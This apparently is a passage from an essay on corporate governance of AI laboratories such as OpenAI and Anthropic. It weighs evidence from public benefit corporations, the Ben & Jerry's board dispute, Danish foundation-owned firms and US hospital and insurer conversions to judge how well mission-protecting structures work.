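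Tallarita's evidence matters for PBCs, whose directors also have wide discretion, because outsiders cannot enforce how they use it. But the study looked at company sales, when a mission is unusually vulnerable because managers may be about to leave and shareholders are comparing bids. The directors in the study were also allowed to consider people other than shareholders, while a PBC's directors are required to. At OpenAI, directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. The evidence is therefore strongest against giving ordinary directors more discretion and trusting them to use it well.

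Other scholars worry that people appointed to guard a mission may do too much. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, an EIN Presswire summary of their paper of the same name, they describe what happened after Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who choose their own successors, override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

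The scholars see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors nearly wiped out the value of the investors' stakes and lost their positions. They count only three companies with guardians of this kind and say that two have gone badly wrong. They think this danger can explain why a supermajority of Anthropic's investors is allowed to override its trust.

The Ben & Jerry's comparison deserves some caution. The scholars report that Unilever lost billions in market value and that its chief executive resigned, but Unilever had also made an unpopular and unsuccessful bid for another company's consumer health business in that period. Ben & Jerry's was also a small subsidiary, so its directors could impose large costs on a parent whose main business they did not run. At Anthropic, the trust's directors are responsible for the whole company, so the consequences of their decisions would affect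 them more directly. The OpenAI case is a closer comparison, though the directors' mistake there may have been poor preparation rather than excessive zeal.

Some writers think OpenAI's formal overseers had very little influence. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* goes too far in calling OpenAI a "Microsoft satellite" from 2019 onwards. It uses the label because Microsoft's investment gave Microsoft access to the models and a chance to steer the research, but OpenAI's board still dismissed Altman without warning Microsoft and briefly considered a merger with Anthropic.

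### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

PBCs are too new to provide a good base rate. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, notes that the form first appeared in Maryland in 2010 and in Delaware in 2013. It suggests looking at older companies in which a trust or foundation holds the board votes but little or none of the equity. Foundations control many Danish companies, though they usually also own a substantial stake. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, holds about 28% of the drug maker's capital and 77% of its votes.

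Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than those with other kinds of owner.

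These results are evidence against the idea that a company without profit-seeking owners must fail. But founders often gave their foundations companies that were already successful, so some of those companies would probably have lasted under any owner. The studies also mostly measure profit, stability and survival, which don't show whether an owner would delay a dangerous product. And the Danish state supervises the foundations and must approve changes to their charters, which makes their purposes harder to rewrite than Anthropic's safety policy.

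Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) found better results where the foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers. The OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with the company, so it lacks much of that separation.

The comparison is weakest on capital. A Danish foundation can keep control for generations if its company funds growth mainly from profits, but a laboratory that repeatedly sells new shares dilutes its foundation's stake. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company each year, and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's 26% stake would shrink to about 15% in five years. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then require the votes of about 79% of the shares held by other stockholders, down from 90%. The Foundation would keep its sole right to appoint directors, but it would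 have a smaller financial stake and depend more on investors who could refuse to fund the next round.

### Hospitals and insurers that converted

Many nonprofits in US health care have become for-profit companies. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. The researchers found no difference in how death rates changed, or in the share of poor and minority patients the hospitals treated.

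*Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002), an earlier study, was less reassuring. It found that in the first one to two years after hospitals converted to for-profit ownership, deaths rose, staffing fell and profits increased markedly. The decline in quality was much smaller in later years. The study did not find a similar decline when for-profit hospitals moved to nonprofit or government ownership. The studies cover different periods, and hospitals often convert because they are in financial trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of new ownership from those of the financial trouble.

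The effect of a health insurer's conversion to for-profit status seems to depend on its market power. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied conversions by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers in 11 states. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums. If this carries over to AI, a laboratory that gives up its charitable form while it faces many competitors may behave much as before until it has a commanding lead, which is also when OpenAI's profit caps would have mattered most.

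In the health studies, profits rise after conversion, but the findings conflict on whether quality suffers. Picone and colleagues measured deaths partly because outsiders judging a hospital find them difficult to monitor. Outsiders also struggle to see how carefully an AI laboratory tests its models, so testing is a likely place to save money. Researchers could detect the change in hospitals because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, records what happens to millions of patients in the same way whoever owns the hospital, but no public body keeps comparable records of what happens inside AI laboratories.

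Even with better records, researchers would learn little about the worst risks. Suppose a change of structure doubled each laboratory's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. If ten laboratories operated for five years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 61% at the lower risk and 36% at the higher one. Five years without a catastrophe would be fairly likely in either case, so a researcher who counted only catastrophes could easily conclude that the change had done no harm.
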